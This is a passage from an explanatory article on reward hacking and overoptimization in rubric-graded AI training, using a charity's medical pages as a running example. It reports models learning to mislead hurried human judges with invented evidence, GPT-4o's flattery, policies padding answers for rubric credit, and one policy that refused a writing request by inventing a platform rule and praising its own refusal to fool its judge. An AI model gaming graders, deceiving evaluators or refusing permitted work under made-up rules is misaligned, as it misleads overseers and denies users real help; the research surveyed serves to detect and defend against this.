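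Twenty-five experts then compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes for each comparison, or 225 hours in all. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave its plans an average of 7.9 out of ten, compared with 7.3 for the untrained model's. When all three experts agreed, the trained model won 31 times and lost twice. The conference version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* adds that experts preferred its plans to those of Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger model, for 59.6% of goals.

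The experts didn't prefer everything about the trained plans:

| What the experts compared | Share preferring the trained model |
|---|---|
| Meeting the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely research outcome | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility, without needless steps | 36.4% |

Goel and colleagues suspect that the grader was poor at judging cost and effort. During training, its scores for the plans' efficiency rose, while those from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, fell. Researchers can cut unnecessary steps from the plans, but a patient can't easily simplify an overcomplicated page.

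*PaperGym*, a later project that also trains models on research papers, objects that a policy can earn its reward by paraphrasing the goal when the goal and the criteria come from the same material. Half of the criteria in the sample rubric that Goel and colleagues print do restate requirements from the goal, such as that the method be fully automated. But paraphrasing can't easily explain why experts also found the plans sounder. A more serious limitation is that nobody carried out the plans, so the experts were judging how promising the research looked.

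### The overoptimization curve

Whether training against a grader helps can depend on when it stops. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* without new human judgments. They used one large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of answers the large model had labelled, then optimized a policy against each smaller model and tracked the large model's score. At first both models' scores rose, but eventually the large model's score fell while the smaller model's score kept rising, an effect called *overoptimization*.

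Gao and colleagues measured how far optimization had moved the policy by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. They found that two simple formulas fitted the true score, one for best-of-*n* and one for reinforcement learning:

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*,

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

In both formulas, α describes how quickly quality improves at first and β how strongly overoptimization reduces that gain. For best-of-*n*, the slope is α − 2β*d*, so quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks where log *d* = α/β − 1.

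With best-of-*n*, the divergence depends only on the number of drafts: KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If we invent the values α = 1 and β = 0.3, quality peaks at *d* = 1.67, which corresponds to 43 drafts:

| Drafts per question | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.74 |
| 43 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 0.16 |

The charity's plan to choose among eight drafts would be safe here and would achieve most of the possible gain. Choosing among 60,000 would lose nearly all of that gain, because such a large search mostly finds pages that the grader overrates. Gao and colleagues proposed their best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it later predicted the results for 60,000.

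Larger reward models and more training comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more. The usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the starting model, worked no better than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

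They also explain why random errors in the grader are not enough to produce the decline. Suppose a page's score is its true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. On average, each extra point of score then brings

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

points of quality. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real. That is a poor return, but quality never falls. Since quality did fall, the graders' errors must have been of another kind, such as a consistent tendency to overrate certain unusual answers.

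Later work has found the same curve in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. Correcting the objective for length did not prevent the decline. Goel and colleagues also saw grades diverge when the grader used a rubric. After about step 120 of training, their grader's marks kept improving, but Claude Sonnet 4's marks no longer kept pace, and the plans began to fill with superfluous detail, so they used the model from step 100.

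Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimization a given number of human comparisons can support. They concluded that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the permitted KL divergence from the starting policy. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimization brings no benefit and risks doing harm. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model playing the part of people.

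Because logarithms grow very slowly, the formula suggests that increasing the charity's comparisons sixtyfold, from 5,000 to 300,000, would raise the achievable gain by only about 22%. This estimate leaves out a factor for how well comparisons from one question carry over to others, and it assumes that the comparisons reflect what the charity wants. If all the doctors liked reassuring pages too much, more comparisons would only make the reward model reproduce that preference more accurately.

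### When people supply the approval

That problem arises even if people grade every answer themselves. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on human preferences and then asked people to judge the models' answers within a few minutes. The tasks were programming problems and questions about long texts, all with known solutions, so the researchers could tell when the judges were wrong. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

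The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. They also wrote programs that passed the simple tests a person would try but were harder to read. Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, but they were rewarded for approval, and evaluators who are short of time approve a convincing wrong answer as readily as a right one. The charity's doctors might also approve a fluent page with a wrong dose if they had only five minutes to read it. More time, or a reference to check against, would probably help, so the result applies most strongly to hurried judgments.

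OpenAI had a similar problem with a product in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of release because the model flattered users and endorsed doubtful ideas. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The model had done well in the company's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

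The company had changed several things at once, so its explanation is tentative. But the testers' vague unease turned out to be more informative than the trial with users, which could hardly have given a clear warning because it measured much the same approval that the new reward was increasing.

### What a weak grader teaches

Models can learn to exploit a rubric, even though a rubric should make flattery less effective by requiring the grader to look for specific content. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, have made the most detailed study of how this happens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. They ran each training twice, changing only the grader from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model.

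A reference panel of three newer models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the same answers with the same rubrics as the training grader but had no influence on training. Any gap between the panel's scores and the training grader's therefore came from the grader's decisions about individual criteria.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit. They then calculated the *exploitation rate*, which is the share of these new credits, weighted by points, that all three panel members rejected. If a policy gained 100 points from new credits and the panel unanimously rejected 40 of those points, the rate would be 40%.

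| Training run | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak grader | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Medicine, strong grader | 92.1% | 15–21% |
| Science, weak grader | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Science, strong grader | 92.1% | 19–28% |

Although the weak grader had an agreement of 83%, about two-thirds of what it newly rewarded by the end of the medical run was wrong by the panel's standard. This rate showed no upward trend under the strong grader. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, did not help. Their medical rate under the weak grader also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

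A rising rate doesn't necessarily mean more errors, because it would also rise if real improvements became rarer. But other measurements suggest that training against the weak grader eventually made the answers worse. The panel's score for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38, then fell to 0.36 while the grader's score kept rising. The researchers also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as judge. The score of the policy trained against the weak grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong grader, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level.

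Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as their grader. The two studies are compatible because, even after the decline, the policy trained with the weak grader scored well above its starting score. Training with a weak grader can improve a model and then, if it continues, undo part of the improvement.

### Three kinds of grading error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the grader credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. They had GPT-5.4 describe each mistake without mentioning its subject, and grouped the descriptions into three kinds. Each has an obvious equivalent in the charity's rubric:

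- **Partial credit for a compound criterion** (36.0%). The rubric asks for at least two signs of serious bleeding, and the grader passes a page that names one.
- **Treating something implied as if the page had stated it** (34.6%). The rubric requires the page to tell the man to keep taking his warfarin. The page says only that he should discuss any changes with his doctor, and the grader infers the rest.
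- **Matching the topic instead of the claim** (29.4%). The rubric asks the page to suggest paracetamol, and the grader accepts a remark that other painkillers are available.

The most common mistake, at 32.9%, was to mark a criterion as met when it required two things and the answer contained only one. The grader did this despite instructions to fail a criterion if any part of it was missing, apart from optional examples. This is a good reason to follow the rule that each criterion should test only one thing.

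The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was almost the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy wrote more and more text that nearly met the criteria, and the grader gave it too much credit. Apparently no exotic trick was involved. This exploitation is hard to spot by reading a few answers, because each looks like a reasonable attempt.

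All of this depends on the panel being right, which is uncertain. The researchers compared the models' decisions with those of medical and science experts, using a measure that averages performance on passes and fails. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training grader scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, about the same as the panel, and the weak one scored 76.3 and 74.5. So when the panel rejects credit that the strong grader gave, it isn't clear which of them an expert would agree with. Requiring all three panel members to agree makes a rejection more credible, but all three could make the same mistake.

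The experts had also graded answers by GPT-4 models, so their labels can't show whether the panel judges the trained policies' answers equally well. The trained policies' answers are the most likely to contain something that fools a judge. The other main limitations are that the policies were small by current standards and that the researchers ran each configuration only once, so they don't know how much the results vary between runs.

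### Good grades for worse answers

A perfect grader would eliminate all three kinds of error, but the policy could still exploit whatever the rubric leaves out. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong grader to the untrained model's answers on 500 questions. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it. The preference also reverses in the paper's detailed counts, which leave out ties and give 86% and 82%.

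The panel also rated several qualities from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics may explain why. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria by what the grader had to check. Criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, made up 90.2% of the weight, while those that rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. During training, the share of the first kind that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share met rose most for criteria about safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and adding a line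 that tells the reader to consult a doctor is about the easiest way to earn a point.

The answers grew to nearly three times their original length. Longer answers contained more claims and therefore more false ones, even though answers that met more of these criteria did not tend to have a higher proportion of false claims. For a patient, the number of false claims matters as well as the proportion. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, a page with 10 claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one error, and a page with 30 has a 79% chance.

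This resembles what the theory of omitted attributes predicts, but it doesn't prove that unbalanced rubrics caused the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that their evidence is correlational and that testing the explanation would require training on differently weighted rubrics. The judges without a rubric weren't neutral, because they were instructed to pay special attention to factual errors and to mark a long answer with several mistakes below a short accurate one. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it tests long answers more strictly than asking which response is better.

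The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench questions, where judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 57% of the cases that weren't ties. HealthBench's criteria are better balanced, with 22.5% of their weight on avoiding faults, but that can't have improved the training, because the same trained model answered both sets of questions. The reversal may have been weaker partly because the model's answers to the HealthBench questions grew less, to 1.7 times their original length.

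Goel and colleagues trained on rubrics too, and their experts preferred the result. Plans grew much longer in early experiments, so they penalised any plan over 750 words. They also checked every criterion against general guidelines about flaws and cost, and stopped training when a stronger judge's scores began to diverge. Any of these precautions, the different subject, or the use of human judges might explain the better outcome. Even so, the experts complained about needless complexity, which is consistent with the ratings in the table above.

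The charity would need the doctors' blind comparisons to detect this second failure, because a better grader would only confirm the higher rubric scores.

### Knowing when to stop

Since a policy can improve before it declines, a trainer would like to know when to stop. The training grader doesn't show this, because its score peaked at or very near the end of all four runs. A panel of stronger models can identify the turning point, but running it at every checkpoint is expensive, and a company training the strongest model available has no stronger models to use.

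Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge, the *self-internalization gap*. They put the rubric into the policy's own instructions and have it write ten answers to each test question. Then they calculate how probable the policy finds each of those answers, per token, when it sees the rubric and when it sees only the question. The gap is the average of

log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question and rubric).

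The average gap is normally negative, because the policy is less likely to write the same answer when it can't see the rubric. As the policy learns to produce such answers without the rubric, the gap moves towards zero. If it instead learns to fool the grader, the gap stops shrinking and may widen again.

In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. In medical runs with three sizes of policy and the weak grader, stopping at the gap's best point lost at most 0.13 percentage points of the panel's score, while following the training grader to the end lost 0.45 to 1.81 points. These losses are small, and in this setting stopping late affected the panel's score less than the choice of grader did.

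The signal also does not detect the second failure. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. The gap measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, and learning an incomplete rubric more thoroughly can make the policy's answers worse.

### Planting a bias and watching it spread

In ordinary training, it is hard to say exactly when exploitation begins or which of the grader's many biases is responsible. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by adding a bias of their own. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores an answer against the rubric and another looks for a single irrelevant feature. The policy's reward is

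rubric score + 0.5 × bonus,

where the bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The researchers can then watch the rubric score and the bonus separately. They tried four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed format. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each of these on medical questions and on instruction following.

The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, sooner in some than in others. Wang and colleagues suspected that it finds a feature sooner if good answers already tend to contain it. To measure this, they took the first 60 steps of training and divided the odds that a successful answer contained the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did:

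| Task | Feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

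The order within each task matches the prediction, though six runs are too few to establish a general rule. The likely cause is the way training assigns credit. When a good answer earns a high reward, everything in it becomes more likely, including features that contributed nothing. A feature that often accompanies good answers therefore spreads early, and the bonus for that feature then keeps it spreading. If the charity's best early pages happened to open with a sympathetic sentence, and its grader gave slightly too much credit for sympathy, the model might soon open every page that way.

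To exploit a feature that the grader rewards, a model must also be able to produce it. Once exploitation had begun, most features spread quickly, but the fixed format spread slowly. When asked for that format, the untrained model produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A more capable model might have less difficulty, so a grader's flaw that is harmless with one model could matter with its successor.

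The self-praise bonus did the most damage. Training on medical questions raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 with the self-praise bonus. General benchmarks didn't always reveal the problem. After instruction-following training with self-praise, the model scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers, up slightly from 10.3. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge may share some of the planted preferences.

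They also built an agent, a language model with tools for searching and analysing data, to identify from training logs when exploitation began. It had access to the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The best version compared early answers with late ones, then narrowed the search, and came within 20 steps of the reference point on average. Two simpler monitors that examined steps one at a time each missed three of the six cases, perhaps because self-praise in a single answer doesn't look like a trend.

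Real graders have several biases at once, and those are subtler than a bonus for blessing the patient. CHERRL's rubric score is itself a model's judgment, so it may be biased too. All six logs contained exploitation, so the charity can't learn from these results how often such an agent would raise a false alarm about a training run without exploitation.

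## Redesigning the reward so that it is harder to game

Stopping a training run at the right moment limits the damage from a flawed reward, but the flaws remain in the next run. The charity could instead change the reward by buying a better grader, rewriting the rubric as the model learns, hiding parts of the rubric, having a program check some criteria, or revising the rubric until pages written by the charity's own nurses score higher. Some of these changes cost almost nothing, and others double the computing bill.

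### A grader that reasons

Mahmoud and colleagues found that a stronger grader gave far less undeserved credit, so a grader that reasons before scoring might do better still. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea at Meta and Yale in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Like Gao and colleagues, they treated the scores of one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the measure of true quality. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller judges to reproduce the scores. Some judges learned to give a score at once, while others also learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. Each judge then supplied the reward for training small policies.

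When the judge scored without reasoning first, the policies eventually got close to full marks from it, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented it. With judges that had learned to reason, the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising until the end of training.

When the researchers read the answers, they found that this apparent success came from a trick. One policy, based on Llama 3.1, had been asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. It refused on the grounds that platform policy forbade it to write text. It then printed a line marking the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct, and invented a rule that banned exactly this request. It did this consistently in the roughly 100 answers that Liu and colleagues inspected. The trick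 still worked after they rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn against it.

This policy's answers also misled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing section of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred them to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the policy, with its 8 billion parameters, above Gemini 2.5. The other two policies scored lower on that benchmark.

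The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b before training would not have predicted any of this. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's marks late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, scores at once | 87.8 | Fell |
| The same, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8 billion, reasons, but never saw gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell |
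| 4 billion, imitates gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8 billion, imitates gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose |

The judges trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may have picked up its blind spots. If a policy learned to exploit them, gpt-oss-120b would also miss the resulting flaws when used to check the policy's work. The charity should therefore be wary of checking its pages with a model that helped to train the grader.

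Judges that reason also need a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues used as many servers for the judge as for the policy, and a full run took about five days. Judges that compared answers in pairs multiplied the training time by roughly six. Any doctor would have rejected the refusals at a glance, so reading a few dozen pages at each stage of training would have been a much easier defence against this particular failure.

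### Credit only for what is on the page

A judge can also give credit for something the answer doesn't contain, which Fan and Yoon (2026) call *vacuous credit* in *MetaRubric*. In their example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The model's answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

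In one test, GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training, deleting everything that satisfied the criterion and leaving the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the general remarks and left the required content, the two judges kept the credit 93.1% and 95.0% of the time. The charity could run this test on its own grader in an afternoon by removing the signs of bleeding from some good pages and checking whether the marks fall.

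A single mistake of this kind can reverse what the policy learns. In the earlier group of four pages about warfarin, the page that recommended naproxen scored 32 points, one more than the group's average of 31, so training would make it more likely. Suppose 6 of those points were for signs of bleeding that the page never named. With correct grading, the page would score 26 against a group average of 29.5, and training would make it less likely.

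Fan and Yoon's remedy is to have the judge give each criterion three scores between 0 and 1. One is for whether the answer satisfies the requirement, another for whether the required content is present, and the third for whether the evidence supports it. The criterion earns only the lowest of the three:

credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support).

If a page says only that the man should discuss any changes with his doctor, the judge might still give it 0.8 on the criterion that it tell him to keep taking warfarin. But the page never tells him that, so its coverage is 0 and it gets no credit. The overall reward has a similar cap, so an answer that makes unsupported claims can't score highly however many criteria it meets. Padding or irrelevant material lowers the reward further.

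Each training question also has a second version in which one important fact is different. The charity might pair the man on warfarin with an otherwise identical man who takes no blood thinner. A page that gives both men the same vague warning would receive a lower reward than one whose advice reflects the difference.

All of this still relies on a judge model to notice that something is missing, and the judges in the deletion test were bad at that. Asking about coverage separately probably helps. When Fan and Yoon removed the evidence checks, a 4-billion-parameter model's score fell by 1.2 points on the accuracy part of HealthBench-Hard and by 2.6 points on a test about dental X-rays.

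### Changing the rubric as the model learns

A fixed rubric stays the same as the policy learns to exploit it. Once the model has learned to insert a line about consulting a doctor, it earns the point for that line on every page, even if it then develops a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. Trainers can add criteria during the run to address new faults. A model compares answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier one, describes the differences that matter, and turns them into new criteria. If the charity's pages had started to open with three sentences of sympathy, this comparison could have produced a criterion against such openings.

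MetaRubric keeps the original requirements and changes their wording and weights between stages of training. It sorts criteria into groups by importance and measures how often the policy fails each group. The weight of a criterion is

*w* = *ω* · e^*τ*,

where *ω* is the basic weight for its level of importance and *τ* is the group's adjustment. After each stage, *τ* increases by *η*(*L* − *L̄*), where *L* is the group's failure rate, *L̄* the average failure rate over all groups, and *η* the step size. If the policy fails one group 40% of the time and the average is 25%, then with *η* = 1 the group's weight rises by about 16%. Limits on *τ* stop a minor criterion from ever outweighing an essential one.

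A model reads the policy's recent answers and rewrites an ambiguous criterion. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". A rewrite takes effect only if it brings the judge closer to a panel's verdicts on held-out answers and a separate review finds that the requirement itself hasn't changed. Without these tests, the rubric could gradually come to reward whatever the policy already does. By the end of training on HealthBench, the method had revised 45% of the 10,448 criteria at least once, and the average criterion had grown from 41 words to 46.

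Fan and Yoon report large gains on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts to which experts have given the answer yes, no or maybe. Much of the gain disappears when the comparison is with the best of the other training algorithms they tried:

| Model | Usual algorithm, fixed judge | Best other algorithm | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
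| Gemma-e2b | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

Each model had one training run per method, so leads of one or two points could be luck. The results on open-ended questions are similar. MetaRubric beat the usual algorithm on HealthBench-Hard for all three models, but another algorithm did slightly better than MetaRubric for Qwen3-4B.

Fan and Yoon also tested whether the improvement came from the finished rubric. They trained Qwen3-4B from the start with MetaRubric's final rubric, and it scored only 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 8.8 for the untrained model, 10.6 for ordinary training with a fixed judge, and 13.0 for the full method. The late revisions apparently corrected faults that one model had at one point in its training, and they were of little use to a model that didn't yet have those faults. So the charity can't pay for a good rubric once and reuse it for every later model.

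### Hiding part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes the simplest remedy. At every training step, a program ignores a random selection of each rubric's criteria, usually 30% or 50% of them, and calculates the reward from the rest. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore raises the reward only some of the time. All the answers to one question are scored on the same reduced rubric so that their scores are comparable. The change takes one line of code and needs no extra calls to the judge.

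Randomly dropping half of the criteria halves each page's expected lead over the group's average. The algorithm rescales the leads, so this halving makes no difference, but a lead that comes from one criterion becomes less steady than an equal lead spread over several. For example, one page might be 10 points ahead because of a single criterion, and another because it does 2 points better on each of five. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, both pages have an expected lead of 5 points, but the standard deviation is 5 points for the first page and about 2.2 for the second. The model should therefore learn to exploit a single criterion more slowly than it learns to improve pages broadly. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation only as an intuition.

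GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards during training. As an outside check on quality, the much more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the policy's answers every 20 steps, using questions that weren't in the training data. With the full rubric, the medical policy's score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. The science policy lost about 22 points after its peak, and late in training all of its answers hit the length limit.

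| Training of the 8-billion-parameter policy | Best score from Sonnet | Average score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, half the criteria dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout barely changed the best score and mostly reduced the decline that followed. A trainer who could recognise the peak would do far better to stop there, since the science policy reached 67.5 at its best without dropout. But recognising the peak requires a trustworthy outside signal. With dropout, the score falls less if training runs past the peak, which is enough reason to use it.

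The medical gains are also within the range of luck. Yang and colleagues repeated only one pair of experiments, dropout with a 4-billion-parameter medical policy. Two runs of the basic method scored 26.2 and 23.1, a larger difference than any medical gain they report. The science results for the larger policy are harder to put down to chance. Even there, GPT-4o-mini still credited about 30% of the criteria that Sonnet rejected as unmet, down from 37%, so most of the undeserved credit survived. (These are shares of all criteria.)

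Dropout works less well when criteria are similar. If two criteria both reward a tidy structure and each has an even chance of being dropped, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. Grouping criteria with similar wording and keeping or dropping each group as a whole solves this and raised Sonnet's scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. Dropping 60% of the criteria left the medical policy slightly worse than no dropout, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters.

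The charity would also have to keep the program from dropping its safety criteria. If the program dropped the penalty for recommending naproxen on half the steps, it wouldn't penalize dangerous pages on those steps. Yang and colleagues mention exempting essential criteria as an extension they haven't tried.

### Exact checks and a narrower view

Some criteria don't need a judge. A program can count the words on the charity's page, look up the helpline's number in a directory, or compare the stated maximum dose of paracetamol with a database. The policy can't use persuasive wording to get partial credit from these checks. Fan and Yoon cite a method called robust rubric rewards, which combines such deterministic checks with limits on what the judge sees.

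An experiment at Meta suggests how much an exact check can help. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a simulated user asks a model for code, and trained a small model on them. They normally selected the conversations by running the proposed solutions against tests. Training on the selected conversations raised the small model's average score on three coding benchmarks from 21.0 to 34.0. When a judge model compared the solutions with the correct answers instead, it let through so much bad material that the average reached only 25.0, and about two-thirds of the gain was lost. Code is the most favourable case for exact checks, though.

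Programs also make mistakes. A search for the word "naproxen" would penalise a page that tells the man to avoid it. The charity should use a program only for questions it can settle, and leave the others to the judge.

Limiting what the judge sees could block some of the tricks that fooled GPT-4.1. In the runs with pairwise judges, a policy learned to add made-up requirements to its answers, and GPT-4.1 treated them as the user's. If a grader sees only the passage about dosage, a paragraph elsewhere that praises the page can't affect its grade. But the grader would also miss contradictions between passages, so somebody still has to judge the whole page.

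MetaRubric contains an example of a narrow view. A small model reads only the answer, without the question or the rubric, and takes a multiple-choice test on the facts that the answer should convey. A program marks the test. For the warfarin page, the small model might have to pick which of four symptoms should send the patient to hospital. Fan and Yoon discard any item that the small model can answer without the page. Self-praise and vague assurances don't help the small model pass. A page that lets the model pass could still be frightening or unpleasant to read.

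### Telling excellent pages from good ones

Errors matter most among the answers that score highest, because training moves the policy towards them. When the training objective is the expected reward minus *β* times the drift, the ideal policy writes each page with a probability proportional to

(its starting probability) × e^(reward/*β*).

Suppose that the starting model writes ordinary pages 90% of the time, good ones 9% and excellent ones 1%, with true rewards of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. With *β* = 0.05, the ideal policy would write excellent pages 44% of the time. If the grader rates ordinary pages 0.1 too high, that share drops only to 41%. If it instead rates good pages 0.1 too high, so that they score the same as excellent ones, the share drops to 10%.

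Many rubrics stop being informative at this point. Nearly every competent page warns against ibuprofen, so that criterion no longer distinguishes between them. To write more useful criteria, the charity would compare two strong pages and identify what makes one better. Perhaps the better page tells the man what to do if he has already taken a tablet. This method requires excellent pages, which must come from stronger models or experts, and there are always more details worth rewarding. Fan and Yoon cite research that improves rubrics this way.

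Giving more weight to existing criteria that separate the answers takes less work, but it may backfire. Yang and colleagues tried increasing the weight of whichever criteria showed the largest differences in scores among the policy's current answers. Late in medical training, this method scored 27.0, below the 28.2 for the ordinary rubric. They suspect that these criteria are often the ones the policy is just starting to game.

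### Rubrics revised until the experts win

The methods so far use models to find what is wrong with a rubric. Meta's researchers used expert writing as the standard instead. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), they removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from published computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Judge models compared the two versions in both orders and chose the model-written version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each task, the model-written version scored higher every time.

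The rubrics tended to reward breadth and fluency and to penalise deliberate omissions, so training a model with such a grader would make it write more slop.

Meta's remedy has the cumbersome name Reinforcement Learning from eXpert-Aligned Rubrics, or RL-XAR. It works like this:

1. The researchers collect passages by experts and have models write alternatives.
2. A model follows a set of instructions to write a rubric for each passage, and a judge scores both versions.
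3. The researchers revise the instructions until the experts' versions score higher.
4. They train a model to write passages that score well on the resulting rubrics.
5. They look for weaknesses in the improved model's writing and repeat the process.

The revisions apply to the instructions for writing rubrics, so the method can produce rubrics for tasks that no expert has done. This would suit the charity, whose nurses can't write an example for every question.

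In a first trial, the researchers revised the instructions using sections from eight papers and tested them on five others. Before the revisions, the machine's sections outscored the experts' by 4.2 points on the test papers. The experts moved ahead in the fourth round of revision and led by 2.76 points after the seventh. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,243 sections from 561 papers. A larger Qwen model gave the rewards, and GPT-5.6 did the final scoring, with the human text fixed at 10:

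| Type of writing | Trained model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | 9.6 | Lowest result on three learned rubrics |
| Stories | 8.2 | 2.8 before training; 6.8 for the next-best leading model |
| Wikipedia articles | 4.0 | 2.7 before training; 7.9 for GPT-5.6 |

Human readers also compared the trained model with the untrained one in blind tests. They preferred the trained model's paper sections by 16 to 2 and its stories by 19 to 1.

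### Whether the slop problem is solved

When Meta's Jason Weston announced this work on 29 September 2026, he wrote, "Claim: we've solved the AI slop problem (!)". Novaknown objects that the human evidence for this amounts to 38 judgments. In 18 of them, the researchers rated sections written for their own papers.

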